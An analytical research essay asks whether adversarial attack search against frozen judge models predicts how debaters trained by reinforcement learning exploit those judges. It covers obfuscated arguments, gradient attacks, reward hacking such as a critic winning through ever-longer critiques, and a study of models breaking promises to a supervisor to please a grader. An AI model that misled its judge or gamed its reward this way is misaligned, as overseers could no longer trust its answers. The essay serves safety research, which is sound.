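# Whether adversarial attack search is a good model of debaters trained by reinforcement learning

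## Background: debate training, obfuscated arguments and adversarial attacks

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot answer, or even check answers to, without help. Two systems argue over an answer, a weaker judge (a person or another model) picks the winner, and the verdict is the reward that trains both systems. The method works only if the judge sides with the truth often enough that the systems learn to win mostly by being right.

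Research on adversarial attacks gives some reason to doubt that. For more than a decade, researchers have used automated searches to find inputs that cause machine-learning models to make mistakes, and these searches also work on the language models now used as judges.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of debate training. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same. After training, a user can take the opening answer without the debate that would follow.

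Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each debater picks the strongest reply available, the debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, and the judge never has to list every consideration in favor of either place. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two champions play the game out and count the score.

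Debate training is useful only if, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both debaters would be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

Irving and colleagues do have a mathematical argument for how hard a problem a weak judge could settle. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, which the judge could never count. If her total is wrong, her count must be wrong for the lower or upper half of the range. Bob names the half, Alice has to defend her count there, and they divide again. After n rounds, a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. More generally, Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a judge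 limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a finished answer from one system can settle problems in the class NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller.

In their one experiment, the judge was a small image classifier trained beforehand to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two players who could see the whole digit, one honest and the other committed to a false label, took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time on the six that the debate produced. The judge stayed fixed throughout, because updating it during the game would have required knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. The players chose each move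 by a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge; they were not trained networks. It was particularly easy to mislead the judge into labelling a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, whereas its mistakes on random pixels were more scattered.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces agents that fool their reward functions. They also considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but rejected the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on consistent lies.

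### How a debater learns

A language model's weights assign a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. This distribution is the model's policy, and reinforcement learning changes it using scores for the model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is a well-known model trained this way.

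One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lays out a round of it. The algorithm draws a batch of prompts, the policy generates a group of outputs for each prompt, and each output receives a reward. The next step, as *RePO* (2025) describes it, is to compare each output with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

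The update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely, and the next round uses the updated policy. Suppose four outputs score 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four had scored 0.25, every advantage would be zero, and their scores would not change the policy. The algorithm usually also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from a reference model's.

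Debate fits into this kind of loop without much trouble. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a proprietary algorithm and a pared-down version of the 2018 game. A proposer writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. The share of votes for the proposer is the proposer's reward, r, and the critic gets 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. (In one variant the proposer also writes a rebuttal before the vote.)

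A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, with a different prompt for each, so every training step adjusts the same weights for proposing and criticising. For each debate, the algorithm picks one turn at random, keeps whatever came before it, and samples several alternative versions of that turn to compare. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed. The debaters reason privately before they write, and the judge sees only what they write. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure how the debaters and the judge were doing, not to train the debaters, because debate is meant for situations where nobody has the correct answers.

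The reward in such a set-up depends on the judge's verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct. A judge exploit is an output that the judge scores well for reasons unrelated to its correctness. For example, if a judge prefers long answers, a debater can earn more reward by writing longer ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when training makes a policy produce such outputs more and more often.

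Even leaving training aside, the evidence that debate helps judges is mixed. According to the review of past work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates did not make judges more accurate in early experiments on reading comprehension. Debate beat advice from a single AI system or person when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied code and logic problems with no information hidden from the judge, and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. As for training, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls debate promising and lists preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

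### Obfuscated arguments

A debate can also go wrong when the judge is careful. The prime-counting debate works because Bob can always tell which half of the range contains Alice's error. The 2018 theory guaranteed this by assuming that debaters have unlimited computation, which actual models don't have. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that this left open whether a dishonest debater gains an advantage when computation is limited.

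Experiments with people had already suggested that the answer could be yes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which human debaters argued over physics questions before human judges. The judges were chosen because they had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument without already knowing the answer. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, exploited ambiguous wording and combined true claims in misleading ways. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to deal with each of these tactics in turn, but they had no fix for the last problem they found, which was that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

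This is the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Any step that someone checks will probably look sound. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one cannot show where the argument goes wrong.

Factoring gives an example. Suppose the debate is about a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors efficiently. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway. To support this, the dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At most two of these thousand claims are false. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but reliably identifying it would amount to factoring the number,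 and a guess would almost certainly pick a true claim.

The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge would have no good way to tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring case itself to cause trouble, since a judge could probably learn to distrust arguments with such a recognisable form. Their physics arguments worried them because they saw no similar warning sign there. They also sketched how the error becomes hard to locate in a formal setting. The dishonest debater splits a false claim into two supporting claims, exactly one of which is false, so that neither debater can tell which. Each further round of splitting halves the chance that any particular claim is the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

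Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checking to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a revised protocol that mitigates obfuscation under certain assumptions. Because obfuscation emerged in the human experiments without anyone planning it, they also suggest that debates in some settings may tend towards it.

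### Attack searches

An adversarial attack, by contrast, is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model err while its weights stay fixed. The attacker picks a goal, such as a wrong label or a high score for a bad answer, and keeps changing the input until the model produces that output.

The search method depends on what the attacker can see. In the standard vocabulary maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), an attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can only send inputs and read the results. Some black-box attackers see the model's confidence scores, while others see only its final decision. With white-box access, an attacker can run a gradient attack, which uses the model's internal derivatives to choose which parts of the input to change. A query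 attack uses only the model's outputs and relies on many tries.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early gradient attack on text. It targeted a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. A gradient measures how steeply the model's error would rise with a small change to each part of the input. One forward and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every possible character substitution, so the search can go straight to the most promising. To get the same information, a query attack would have to test the substitutions one by one. For a story of 500 characters and an alphabet of 70, it would need roughly 35,000 runs of the model to choose a single change.

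The estimates are rough, since swapping one character for another is a jump rather than a small change, but they were good enough for the attack to work. By tracking several promising combinations of changes at once, Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when they counted only errors that it made with at least 90% confidence. A query attack that tried random character changes did much worse. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy at sorting the stories fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

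Text is harder to attack than images, because an image attack can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, whereas a text attack has to replace whole characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read) while preserving the meaning. Attackers can also succeed without access to a model's gradients. NIST reports that recent query attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

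Language models that act as judges have been no more robust to attack than other targets. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a benchmark of 15 attack methods on 12 models, in which the judges were broadly vulnerable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges perform close to chance on the outputs of attack searches, and suggests that the searches may be fitting noise specific to the judge.

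Debate training shares some features with adversarial attack search. A frozen judge scores the outputs, and the process tries many of them and favours those that score well. In the 2018 digit experiment, the debaters were themselves a search with access to the judge. But a language-model debater is a policy trained in a game against an opponent, and its weights change slightly with every round. If a search can fool the judge, does training such a debater amount to running that search?

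## The inference from attack results to trained debaters, and what each side optimizes

To get from attack searches that fool a judge to trained debaters that fool it too, the argument needs four premises:

1. Judges have exploits. For a typical judge, there are wrong outputs that it will score as right.
2. Training rewards a debater for any exploit that the judge accepts.
3. Training is able to find these exploits.
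4. The exploits it finds are the dangerous kind, meaning that they lead the judge to false answers in ways overseers would not notice.

Attack results are direct evidence only for the premise that exploits exist, but that evidence is strong. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that it knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that responses with no bearing on the question fooled many judges across five reasoning benchmarks, in some cases up to 80% of the time. Developers who harden a judge against attacks are trying to remove its exploits, which would make the premise false for that judge.

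The premise that exploiting the judge increases reward is close to true by definition when a single model trains against a frozen judge. In a debate, though, an exploit gets no reward if the opponent's reply brings the judge back to the right verdict, and a KL penalty may outweigh any reward the exploit does get.

Most of the other differences affect whether training can find the exploits. An attacker may have the judge's gradients and can try strings that no language model would write, whereas a debater learns only from outputs it samples. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this limit with a small simulation that uses a table of action probabilities in place of a language model. A trait that correlated with reward became more common during training even though the reward did not depend on it, but a trait that no output displayed could not spread.

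Attack results tell us least about whether the exploits are dangerous, because any attack that changes the verdict counts as a success. If a debater starts winning with gibberish, anyone who reads a few transcripts will see that the run has failed. A false argument that reads well is much more dangerous because it is harder to notice, and the comparison with obfuscated arguments matters for exploits of this kind.

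### What an attack could predict

Whether attack search is a good model of debate training depends on what one wants to predict. A developer might want to know whether an exploit exists, whether training will find one, which one it will find, or when. Knowing that an exploit exists is a reason to monitor a run, but patching the judge in advance requires knowing which exploit to patch, and stopping the run in time requires some idea of when exploitation will begin. A successful attack shows that an exploit exists, but it can be a poor guide to the other three questions.

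Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this gap by training a small model on mathematics problems with frozen judges as the only source of reward. They started from a puzzling result in earlier work, where one judge often failed static tests (which feed the judge ready-made bad answers), yet the policy trained against it never exploited it. A policy did exploit a more accurate judge fine-tuned from the first. When they trained against both judges on hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

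Their wider results support the same conclusion. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 patterns of empty or irrelevant answer, and then ran training 36 times. The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of the runs. It started with the pattern that the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12, and acceptance rates were only loosely related to when exploitation began (a rank correlation of −0.43). The missing factor was how often the policy initially produced each pattern. Multiplying that frequency by the acceptance rate gives the pattern's exposure.

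These policies had no opponent to point out that an answer was empty. In all but three runs, Lyu and colleagues had also fine-tuned the policy beforehand to produce the patterns occasionally. The 12 runs are therefore good evidence about which exploit comes first, but they provide little evidence about how often an ordinary debater would start exploiting its judge.

### The two objectives

Let J(x, y) be the score, from 0 to 1, that a frozen judge gives to output y on question x. An attack search on one question tries to solve:

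maximize J(x, y) over strings y that are wrong answers to x

Training a debater against a fixed opponent tries to solve:

maximize E[J(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀) over the weights that define the policy π

Here E is an average over the training questions and the outputs the policy samples for each. The last term is the KL penalty, where π₀ is the reference model and β sets the penalty's size. In a debate, the judge's score also depends on what the opponent writes, and with co-training the opponent changes too.

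Between these two lies the universal attack, a search for a single string that fools the judge on as many questions as possible.

| | Attack on one question | Universal attack | Debate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | One string | One string | The weights of a model |
| What it maximizes | The judge's score on that question | The judge's average score over many questions | The judge's average score over many questions and sampled outputs, minus any KL charge |
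| Does the output have to be wrong? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does anyone reply? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, and the opponent may be learning too |

The objectives of attack search and debater training nearly coincide in one limiting case, where the debater has no opponent, no KL penalty, unlimited training and enough capacity to learn a separate response to every question. This debater's best policy would be to answer each question with whichever string the judge scores highest. If an attack search has found a wrong answer with a perfect score, the debater could not score higher by answering correctly. Actual training stops far short of this limit because one set of weights has to produce all the answers and each update uses only a handful of samples.

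Reinforcement learning favors exploits that work on many questions. Suppose there are 10,000 training questions, and a debater that argues honestly wins 6,000 of them and loses 4,000. An exploit that turns one of those losses into a win raises the average reward by 0.0001, while one that turns half of them into wins raises it by 0.2, or 2,000 times as much. The broad exploit is also easier to learn, because every question where it succeeds reinforces the same behavior. A debater may see any particular question only a few times in a run, so a trick that works only on that question gets very little reinforcement.

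A universal attack is a closer analogue of training than an attack on one question. The exploit doesn't have to be a fixed string. It could be a habit of writing at length, sounding certain, or steering each debate towards a topic on which the judge is weak. A universal attack can still mislead us about training if it ignores how likely a model is to write the string. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) note in *AdvJudge-Zero* that gradient attacks produce strings too improbable for a policy to sample in training, and they measure what a policy discovers in training separately from how a judge does on static tests.

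A toy model from *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training questions makes breadth matter more. *Physics of RL* (2026) divides a policy's outputs into those that show some pattern of reasoning and those that don't:

expected reward = p · s + (1 − p) · l

The policy shows the pattern with probability p. Its average reward is s when it shows the pattern and l when it relies on skills local to one environment. When s is greater than l, training favors the pattern, but if p starts very small, the local skills may improve enough for l to reach s before the pattern becomes common. Adding environments helps the pattern if it transfers between them and the local skills do not. A pattern that is rarer at the start needs more environments to prevail.

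*Physics of RL* focuses on reasoning about reward, but it notes that much of the discussion applies to any pattern that is rewarded across enough of training. A universal judge exploit would be such a pattern, so more varied questions would reinforce narrow exploits less and broad ones more. The paper's model relies on strong assumptions, and the paper warns against taking the details seriously, so this is still a hypothesis to test on debaters.

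The objectives also differ in that an attacker considers only wrong outputs, while training rewards any output that scores well, right or wrong. If a debater's correct answer already gets full marks, an exploit can't raise its score. Training therefore favors exploits only on questions where honest answers lose. This fits with Lyu and colleagues' observation that their policies exploited judges on hard problems and never on easy ones.

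In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the incentive to mislead the judge differed between the two roles. When the proposer's answer was correct, the critic could earn reward only by misleading the judge. At the peak of training, the proposer was right on about 75% of held-out problems. As the proposer improves, more of the critic's possible reward comes from judge errors. A search for wrong answers that a judge will accept tests only how the proposer could mislead the judge.

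### Exploitation as part of the training objective

The FAR.AI essay argues for taking attack results seriously. It covers alignment methods in which a helper model trains or checks a main model, and rates the main model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper, ratings it describes as subjective. Debate gets "medium" for ability, "high" for incentive and "high" for overall risk. Imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations, also gets "medium" for ability, but "low" for incentive and "low-medium" for overall risk.

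The incentive rating follows from the objective. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that when a helper's feedback is the reward, the main model is trained partly to exploit the helper. Its ability to do so is less clear, and depends on how much computation it can spend on finding an exploit and how much it knows about the helper, from a rough idea of how the helper evaluates answers to full access to the helper's weights. The essay acknowledges that in practice the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights). Its most striking example of a successful attack on a strong system is a superhuman Go program that lost to a policy researchers had trained specifically to beat it.

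The essay gives debate the same ratings as ordinary reinforcement learning from a learned reward model, so debate gets no credit for having an opponent. It argues that scalable oversight methods, including debate, may stop a model from tricking a human, but not from finding outputs that defeat the human and the assisting model together. As a blanket rating, that seems too pessimistic to me, or at least it assumes the answer to an empirical question, because the main thing debate adds is an opponent with a stake in exposing the exploit.

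Still, even a weak optimizer can find an exploit. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost all prompts, because the judge favored long critiques. No one had searched for this weakness. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players, and they kept it in check with limits of up to 150 words. The exploit was broad and easy to find by chance, as one would expect from the comparison of objectives, and it was also easy to notice.

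### Whether a debater would go looking for exploits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to inferring what a trained model pursues from what its training rewarded. The essay deals with policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes group relative policy optimization. In these algorithms, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can, each press strengthens the AI's routines for spotting trash and picking it up. The AI may later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, since training has never strengthened a habit of seeking button presses. Proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward require the learner to explore far more thoroughly than any real system does.

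In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Turner and Baker imagine a boy who cares about working hard and another who cares about his mother's evaluation of how hard he works. At first the two behave alike. As the second boy gets smarter, he notices flaws in his mother's judgment and starts to exploit them, while the first has no reason to look for any. Turner and Baker doubt that any grader could withstand a very capable system that, like the second boy, cares about its evaluation. But Turner's *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022) concludes that the grader doesn't have to, provided training instills the goal itself and not a desire for good grades.

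Applied to debate, this would considerably lower the standard the judge has to meet. A debater that cared about being right would not search for the judge's blind spots. The judge would have to be reliable on the arguments debaters make during training, but its failures on strings that only an attack search would try could be harmless.

Turner and Baker limit their objection to systems that are motivated by a grader's verdict, and do not extend it to using a grader in training. If a debater produces a false argument and the judge rewards it, the update makes similar arguments more likely, whatever the debater cares about. Critics of the essays made this point in online replies. Some distinguished what the training algorithm pushes towards, which is higher reward, from what the resulting policy aims at. Another reply was that Turner's case against graders is strongest for simple ones that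 are never updated and face an enormous space of possible plans. A frozen judge reading free-form arguments fits that description fairly closely.

Turner replies to the argument from selection that selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that reliably goes along with reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that care about it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Redwood Research, 2025) states the principle more neutrally, saying that we should expect the patterns of thought that lead to behavior which gets those patterns selected. On that view, the outcome for a debater depends on the judge. If honest argument nearly always wins, training strengthens honest argument, but each exploit that works on the judge strengthens some other pattern.

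By 2025 reward hacking was common enough that people asked Turner whether it had refuted the 2022 essay. Turner replies in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that the term covers two different behaviors. In specification gaming, a model finds unintended ways to produce high-scoring outputs, such as hardcoding the answers to a set of tests. In reward optimization, a model pursues the reward signal for its own sake. One of Turner's examples is a model that searches, while answering, for an input that maximally activates its reward model. A debater that did this would itself be running an attack search. Turner agrees that frontier models often game specifications but denies that reinforcement learning has made them reward optimizers. In an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in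 only 8 of 33,000 trials.

The critic that learned to write longer critiques was gaming its specification in this sense. Turner's objection is therefore compatible with the claim that training rewards exploits, and even that it finds some of them. The objection counts against seeing a trained debater as an attacker who will keep looking until something works.

Since 2022, Turner has also come to think reward optimization more likely. Language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about reward can occur early and training can strengthen them, which the 2022 essay did not anticipate. Turner still predicts that standard training will not produce reward optimization spontaneously. A model would count against this prediction if it chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, and did so by acting on the reward signal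 itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the most relevant evidence since then. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each of several checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Invented documents taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. At a late checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the other copy. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to favor the grader's preferences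 over those of users or developers also rose on average during training, though the change varied between evaluations.

This falls short of what Turner said would count. The models did what they believed the grader rewarded, without tampering with the grader, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to establish whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. For debate, that distinction may matter less than the trend. A debater that acts on its beliefs about the judge doesn't have to find an exploit by chance. If it has reason to think the judge favors long critiques, it can write one at the first opportunity, and the reward will then strengthen both the tendency to write long critiques and the habit of thinking about the judge. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty tasks, so it is still unknown how far debate training, where an opponent can object,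 produces this habit.

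## Searching with the judge's gradients and searching with its scores alone

An attacker with the judge's weights can compute the gradient of the judge's score, while a debater in training receives only the score. Gradient attacks therefore overstate how quickly a debater will find an exploit during training. The size of the overstatement is harder to estimate, because training partly makes up for the missing gradients in other ways.

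### What one evaluation provides

Inside the judge, every token is a vector, called its embedding. Write eᵢ for the embedding of the token at position i of an answer, and e(a) for the embedding of some other token a. A gradient attack estimates the effect of putting a at position i much as Ebrahimi and colleagues did with characters:

change in score ≈ (e(a) − eᵢ) · ∂J/∂eᵢ

The derivative ∂J/∂eᵢ is the direction in which the score rises fastest as the embedding at position i changes. For an answer of 133 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, one backward pass is enough to estimate the effects of about 4.3 million single-token substitutions. The attacker then runs the judge on a few of the most promising substitutions to see which ones raise the score.

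Training a debater uses a different derivative:

∇E[J] = E[(J(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x)]

Here the gradients are with respect to the policy's weights, the average is over outputs sampled from the policy, and b is a baseline such as the group's average score. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that would make output y more likely. The formula doesn't differentiate the judge, which contributes only one number that determines whether training makes that change or its opposite, and how strongly.

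An output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the judge's single score multiplies the term for every token. *EPIG-Tree* (Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization as collapsing a whole trajectory into a single scalar. If one sentence of a critique swayed the judge, the update reinforces all the other sentences too.

A toy example shows how much noise this adds. Suppose a critique has 801 tokens, each a coin flip between two words, and the verdict depends only on the first. Every sampled critique pushes the policy the right way on the first token. It also pushes the policy just as hard on each of the other 800, in random directions that cancel only when averaged over many critiques. With eight critiques, the noise in the update is ten times as large as the signal, and it takes 800 critiques to make them equal. One evaluation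 of the judge's gradient would show that the other 800 tokens made no difference. A real language model shares its weights across tokens, so the numbers would differ, but the problem is the same. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025), which trains image generators with this formula, notes that its variance grows with the number of steps that share one reward.

Better sampling can reduce the noise. Khomich and colleagues' method branches a trajectory at the points where another continuation would most improve the gradient estimate per unit of compute. It reached a win rate of 85% on Wordle, compared with 79% for the ordinary algorithm. Resampling one turn at a time, as Kenton and colleagues do, should also help, because differences in the earlier turns then add no noise to the comparison.

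### What the theory predicts

Optimization theorists call a search that uses only function values zeroth-order, and one that uses gradients first-order. The standard comparison is *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013), which studied methods that evaluate a function at two nearby points and use the difference to estimate the slope in a random direction. Averaged over many random directions, these slopes recover the gradient. With d quantities to adjust, the error after k steps shrinks like √(d/k), compared with √(1/k) using true gradients, so the zeroth-order search needs about d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method restricted to such function values can do much better in the worst case.

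The theorem does not apply directly to training a language model with reinforcement learning. If it did, with d as the number of weights, reinforcement learning would need billions of times as many steps as a method with gradients, and it would never work. The theorem covers convex functions, which have no misleading local optima, and a judge's score is far from convex. A policy gradient also includes the exact derivative of the policy's own log-probabilities and lacks only the derivative of the judge's score. Finally, the worst case assumes that all d directions matter, but in practice a small part of the space of possible changes may be enough.

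*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives good evidence for that last point. It tests low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained in place of a model's own. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the smallest possible adapter, which added about 3 million weights to a model with 8 billion, did as well as training all the weights.

### How many bits a verdict carries

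Thinking Machines had expected this result because reinforcement learning supplies little information. In supervised learning, every token of the training text is a target, so the number of bits grows with the text's length. A policy-gradient algorithm gets a roughly constant number of bits per episode, regardless of the episode's length. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt supplies one bit, the run supplies about 320,000 bits, which is about a tenth of the number of weights in the smallest adapter.

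A graded score can carry more information than a yes-or-no verdict, which carries at most one bit. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Kenton and colleagues' judge casts eight votes, so the total can take nine values and carries at most 3.2 bits. The critic's reward adds no information because it follows from the proposer's. Predictable verdicts carry much less. If a judge accepts 95% of answers, its yes-or-no verdict carries 0.29 bits on average.

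The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4's weights could store about 3 bits for every token of its training text, while a debate can run to thousands of tokens and yield a single verdict.

A debater can still learn a lot about its judge from the few bits that its reward provides, for reasons given in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and strong gains sometimes appear within ten. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful outputs provides far more bits but works less well. The essay's explanation, which it labels speculative, is that most of the bits in supervised learning concern the exact wording of the text, while the few bits in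 reinforcement learning all concern success at the task. Those few bits are enough if the starting model is already close to the behavior that the reward favors, but they would not be enough to learn a language from scratch.

The essay assumes for the sake of argument that the reward is correct, but its reasoning also applies when the reward is wrong. If a judge scores long critiques higher, its verdicts provide well-targeted information about length. The model already writes critiques of varying length, so a few bits are enough to teach it to write longer ones. Specifying an arbitrary 20-token string takes about 300 bits. A training run supplies far more than that in total, but its verdicts contain no information about the string until the policy samples something close to it.

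### Eight tries per question

A small research project could realistically train debaters for 100 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight debates per question. That produces 512 debates per step and 51,200 in all, but the policy gets only eight tries at a question each time it comes up. If the training set has 3,200 questions, each comes up twice. The judge's verdicts on all the debates amount to 51,200 numbers, while one backward pass in a gradient attack returns about 545,000, given 133 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each.

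An attack search puts many iterations into each input. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran a gradient search for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, looking for inputs that a reward model would score highly. The searches took about eight hours on one high-end processor. Giving 1,000 iterations to each of the 6,400 question visits in the debate run would take 6.4 million iterations. Even with that much effort per input, having gradients does not guarantee that a search will find a spectacular failure. Kwa and colleagues got modest results, with a best input that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary outputs.

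Larger training runs narrow the gap in total effort more than the gap per question. Thinking Machines estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model related to DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 5.3 million episodes, about a hundred times as many as in the debate run above. The model still made only 16 attempts each time it was given a question.

However, all of training's attempts adjust the same weights. Suppose 5% of a policy's critiques open with a confident declaration that the proposal is wrong, and that this sways the judge. In a step of 512 debates, split into 64 groups of eight on the same question, about 26 critiques will open this way, and about a third of the groups will include at least one. In each of those groups, the algorithm compares critiques with and without the declaration. Together these comparisons can be enough for the policy to learn the habit and apply it to questions it has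 never seen. An attack on one question has to start again for the next. Comparing training's eight tries per question with an attack's 1,000 iterations is therefore misleading, unless the exploit works on only one question.

A debater that reasons privately may also do some of the searching before the judge sees anything, by considering several arguments and submitting the one it expects to work best. A debater from the judge's own model family, like those that Kenton and colleagues trained, has probably learned from much of the same text, so its own reaction to an argument is a reasonable guess at the judge's. Attackers rely on the same kind of similarity when they develop an attack on a model they can inspect and then try it on one they can't. Each guess takes some private reasoning but no verdict, so the number of verdicts understates how much the debater has searched. Private searching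 helps less if the debater predicts the judge poorly, as it might when the judge is a person or a very different model.

### Image generation as a natural experiment

Developers of debate training can't use the judge's gradients without some approximation, because each token is a discrete choice and has no derivative. Developers of image generators can, because a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of continuous steps. If the reward comes from a neural network that scores the finished image, developers can carry its gradient back through those steps to the generator's weights. They can also ignore the gradient and use reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried both methods on the same rewards.

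In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to maximize an aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of an animal. Backpropagating the reward was more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning. That figure is outdated, since it comes from an old generator and an early algorithm, but a 2025 survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, still reports that gradient methods have clear advantages in speed and often in final performance.

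Clark and colleagues' experiments also illustrate the benefit of sharing weights across prompts. An earlier method uses gradients to adjust the starting noise of one image at a time, and has to repeat the whole optimization for every prompt. Their trained generator instead applied the style it learned from 45 animals to other subjects. A larger version, trained on several rewards at once, sometimes applied what it learned too broadly, producing detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple style. A debater could similarly use a habit that pleases its judge where it doesn't fit.

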